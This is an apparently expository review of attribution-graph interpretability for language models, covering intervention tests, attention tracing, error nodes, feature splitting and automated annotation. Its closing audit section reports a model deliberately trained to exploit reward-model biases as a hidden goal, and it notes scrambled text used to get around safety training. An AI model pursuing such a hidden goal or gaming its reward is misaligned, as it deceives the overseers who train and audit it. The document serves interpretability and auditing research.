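In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a larger version of the Dallas experiment, with matched random features, as described earlier, as a stronger control. They used an automated procedure to label features in Gemma-2-2B, then suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another. They let attention patterns change, so the direct effects were not forced. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer.

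| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

On the state capitals, features chosen for their high influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, succeeded in only 4.2% of cases, so the labels did more than identify important features. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Losing the right answer is therefore poor evidence for a graph, much weaker than arriving at a specific predicted answer.

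The success rates are still best cases. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They ran a comparable search for the random controls, so the gap between the columns is informative, but 72.8% isn't the success rate of one intervention fixed in advance. Some combinations also amplified features for the target capital, and those can succeed without any step through the state. Birardi and Paulo say they have not identified the full mechanism.

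Random features are a weak baseline, though, and a graph should also beat simpler ways of choosing which features to change. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, made that comparison in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red along with three others, chosen either from the red feature's attribution graph or because they were often active when it was. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 240 images per method.

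Without intervention, 36.2% of the images had the requested colour. Suppressing the red feature alone raised this to 56.2%, adding the co-active features raised it to 76.7%, and adding the features from the graph raised it to 82.1%. Most of the improvement in colour was therefore available without a graph, and the difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. However, using the graph's features did less damage, destroying the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for co-activation.

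Mazur and colleagues also tested a prediction that an intervention would have no effect. Such tests are rarer, and they are useful because a method that damages the model would fail them. The graph for a feature representing reflections had one dominant source in the previous layer. Suppressing that source weakened or removed the reflection in many images. Suppressing two features from the same layer, each with about 1% of its direct attribution, left all 85 test images unchanged.

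### Whose features are they?

Šekrst and Geld, writing in October 2026, accept the Dallas intervention as the best available standard for an explanation of this kind. Anthropic's researchers read the result from the original model's output, so the check is partly independent of the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld still object, correctly, that the manipulated features belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing Haiku's activity in the pattern called "Texas" has the predicted effect on its answer, but Haiku might not treat that pattern as a unit. The pattern could be one piece of a larger representation, or a mixture of several.

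Šekrst and Geld are less accurate when they say that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's. Researchers train a CLT to match those outputs, but Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by whether the replacement model and the original respond alike to interventions. A narrower version of the criticism still holds, because interventions can't distinguish two mechanisms that respond alike to every change researchers have tried. The measured errors after several layers would have given Šekrst and Geld a stronger argument than the definition did.

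They also argue that the approach doesn't scale, since each graph takes a lot of human work while people use a production model billions of times a day. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions, so much of the testing can be automated. But they tested only two-step factual questions with known answers. Predicting what an intervention should change is much harder when the model is refusing a request or giving advice.

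Another response to the objection is to check whether a method that doesn't use a transcoder gives the same result. Šekrst and Geld describe work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) on natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a language model describes the model's internal activity in English and another copy reconstructs the activity from the description. At the line break of a couplet, the description mentioned an intention to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed the activity from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This result supports the claim that the plan is present at the line break. However, like the injection of "green", the steering shows only that the model will follow a plan it has been given.

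In another of their cases, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The English descriptions suggested that it was using a cached answer, and attribution graphs supported this hypothesis. Because the hypothesis didn't come from the graphs, this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two graphs from the same CLT, which could easily share the same mistake.

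## What the graphs leave out and how researchers are filling the gaps

An intervention can only test a mechanism that the graph shows, and many graphs show nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to quantify. They published only successful case studies, which they call a biased sample. They add that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

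The case studies therefore don't show how common their mechanisms are. A behaviour that depends on something the method can't represent would probably not have become a case study, so the published cases would look much the same even if most of Haiku's behaviour depended on such things. But the main reasons the method fails are known, and a reader can learn to spot most of them.

### Attention

The method freezes attention patterns, so the graphs show what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts.

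One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". In effect, it attributes the output to the word's earlier appearance, but "visiting" appeared earlier too. Older methods could already explain this kind of copying in very small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step backward.

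The omission is more serious when the answer depends on factual knowledge. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to features active on the tokens after "(B)", but does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

A strong edge from a word in the prompt straight to the same word in the answer is suspicious when the prompt contained several candidates and no node distinguishes between them. A word with surprisingly little influence is another warning sign. In the acronym example, the full name was "The National Digital Analytics Group", yet "National" hardly affected the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly by changing what the model attended to.

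Anthropic's researchers addressed this gap four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly an attention head, one of the parallel units in each attention layer, attends from one position to another. In a standard layer, this score is

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that draws information, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it might draw from, and $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix. Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

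$$a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the first position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the second. A large positive term means this pair of features increases the head's attention between the two positions. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads are worth explaining.

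For Aunt Sally, this produced a two-step explanation. At the word "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", which carries over the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from what these heads could detect at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

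To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, so they suspect that when one head stops attending, another in a later layer compensates. Constrained patching freezes every attention pattern, so the experiments in the original papers may overstate how much some features matter when the model can compensate.

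For the World War II question, the decisive heads favour positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and injecting them into A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. But they couldn't work out how Haiku recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the relevant inputs.

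Older attribution graphs add up the contributions of all attention heads, so they would hide differences in which heads carry information. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on the word "banana" contributed to both answers through different heads, whereas the researchers had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question. One set of heads attends when the colour fits, and another when it clashes. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

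One drawback of the method is that the number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues instead used features from the residual stream at every layer. As a result, effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. They must still search by hand for cases where a head ignored a position because something suppressed that position's score.

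Other researchers replace the attention layers too. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, builds "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with units of Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used Lorsa and transcoders to replace the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model. It recovered a graph of the Aunt Sally kind of copying, but the model was too weak to show much else. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Each attention node lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention. A possible weakness is that replacing attention adds another source of error. When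 Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways of adding attention features to transcoder graphs, error nodes dominated the results.

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave a model extra training so that it attends to fewer positions. Explaining 90% of the attention behind its graph edges took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. Because the explanation applies to the retrained model, this approach is more useful to a developer willing to deploy that model than to someone studying an existing one.

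These extensions are not yet the default. Hanna and Ameisen used the standard open-source library for their 2026 planning study and still froze attention. Birardi and Paulo froze attention when building their graphs but let it vary in their interventions. They suggest this mismatch plausibly explains some of the failed swaps.

### Error nodes

Error nodes are the easiest gap to see. In one example, Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled spelling, for an office macro that searches for passwords. Features related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. This didn't surprise them, because the CLT is likely to do badly on text so unlike a typical prompt. The failure matters, though, because people who try to get around a model's safety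 training often use strange text on purpose.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes, and it is usually lower. In a hypothetical graph where every path has three steps and errors supply a fifth of the input at each step, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. On an example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph from single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

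Neither score shows where the errors fall. A graph with good scores can still have an error node as the main input to the one feature that matters, as happened with the "correct answer" features, so a reader should check the inputs to each step of a claimed mechanism. The errors are also more than noise. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from circuits built on residual-stream features severely disrupts the model.

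Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind compared their experience in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) and concluded that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. They tried to fix this by training transcoders for GPT-2 further, so that the uncorrected replacement model's predictions would be closer to the original's. The gap between the predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, which shows that more accurate predictions don't guarantee a more traceable graph.

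### Inactive features

An attribution graph normally contains only features that are active on the prompt. Sometimes the model behaves as it does because a feature was inactive, and the graph doesn't show this. A reader can recognize the omission only from the question they are trying to answer, which will usually be why the model did not do something.

Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied how Haiku avoids making things up. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball", but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, so declining to answer appears to be Haiku's default. "Unknown name" features add to the group's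 activation.

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, so a graph of the answer "Basketball" wouldn't explain why Haiku answered at all. The researchers compared the two prompts, looking for features that were active on at least one of them, and then traced what acted on the "can't answer" features in the Jordan case. They found that features for known people and known answers were suppressing them.

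The results of most interventions were consistent with the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The researchers also expected that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt would produce a refusal, but it did not. The features for Jordan may have still been suppressing "can't answer" strongly enough to outweigh the change. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

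Even a partial account helped explain one of Haiku's mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognized his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

Paired prompts work well when a researcher can think of the right contrast. But that requires some idea of what the model might have done instead, so the researcher loses part of the advantage of exploring without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that become active. The 2025 review by several laboratories still lists how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question.

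### Features that are too specific

Many graphs contain features with labels such as "say during". Each "say during" feature seems to represent something narrower than its label suggests, perhaps one type of context in which "during" is likely. Ameisen and colleagues checked twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

This problem, known as feature splitting, got worse as the CLT got larger. A larger CLT also leaves less of the model's activity unexplained, so reducing the errors tends to split features further. A general feature can also stop responding to cases that more specific features cover, so that a feature for American cities stays inactive for New York and Los Angeles. In a graph, a supernode whose label is broader than that of any feature in it is a sign of splitting. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph, for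 example, responds mainly to law and government in Texas.

Splitting makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different features may play the same part in each. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the sharing they find between prompts as a lower bound. Splitting may also make a graph misrepresent the mechanism. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas the addition graphs show separate lookup features for particular combinations of digits. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards preserving information and not geometry. They compare a graph to an execution trace, which records how a program handled one input but not the general algorithm.

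Researchers usually work around splitting by grouping features by hand, and two projects from 2026 automate this step. Birardi and Paulo compare each feature's activity across a handful of related prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is" in that prompt and on "the" or "as" in others, always just before "capital", so their program labelled it "say capital" rather than treating it as a detector for the word "is". The program uses fixed rules of this kind to sort features into four roles and merge those with the same role and name.

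In Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt, the program grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, giving a replacement score of 0.53. A published human version groups 21 features into five supernodes and scores 0.30. Birardi and Paulo then tried to redirect the model from the capitals of the 49 other states to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states using the program's labels for the Dallas graph, 38 using the human labels and none using random features. The first two results are close partly because the program supplied the features to suppress in both conditions. The researchers also tuned the thresholds on pilot examples and didn't measure how much the choice of thresholds affects the results.

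Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes, then groups the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one, whereas a researcher would need one or two hours to do the same work.

They compared the automated groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and chose which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that supernode. It was right 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for the automated ones when the program grouped the 50 most influential features. In a second test, the model had to pick out texts that activate the supernode's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. The first test favours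 the program, which formed its groups from the same kind of description, while people may group features by what they do in the graph. Neither score shows that a group acts as a unit in the model.

A test on 100 questions like the Dallas one is more relevant to mechanisms. In 97 of them, the program found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. But the program does not use the graph's edges or the layer and position of each feature. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It seems most dependable where researchers already know what the intermediate step should be.

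Patel and colleagues also tried the method on text where they didn't already know the mechanism. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select the ten most interesting, and judged two of those worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active when Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests planning, but this is still a hypothesis. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so it is unknown how many interesting mechanisms the filter missed.

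### What a clean audit is worth

A safety audit would use graphs to look for deception, hidden goals or other worrying reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues had some success looking for a hidden goal in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even on unrelated topics. One bias was to put chocolate in recipes. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for a soup, and suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". However, the researchers knew what to look for because they knew which biases the training had targeted.

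Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding a problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method might well miss the computation that matters for safety, and that in a formal safety case, a search that found nothing would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the method would expose a quarter of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would then lower the auditor's estimate only to about 7.7%.

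Checking more prompts would help less than one might expect, because the gaps are systematic. If a harmful decision depends on what the model attends to, every graph with frozen attention will leave out the reason for it. Auditors would also need to know the detection rate, which is different from the share of prompts on which the graphs give satisfying insight. *The Circuits Research Landscape* proposes measuring it with a benchmark of models that have hidden knowledge or goals of varying complexity. Researchers could then test how often and how quickly each method uncovers what is hidden.
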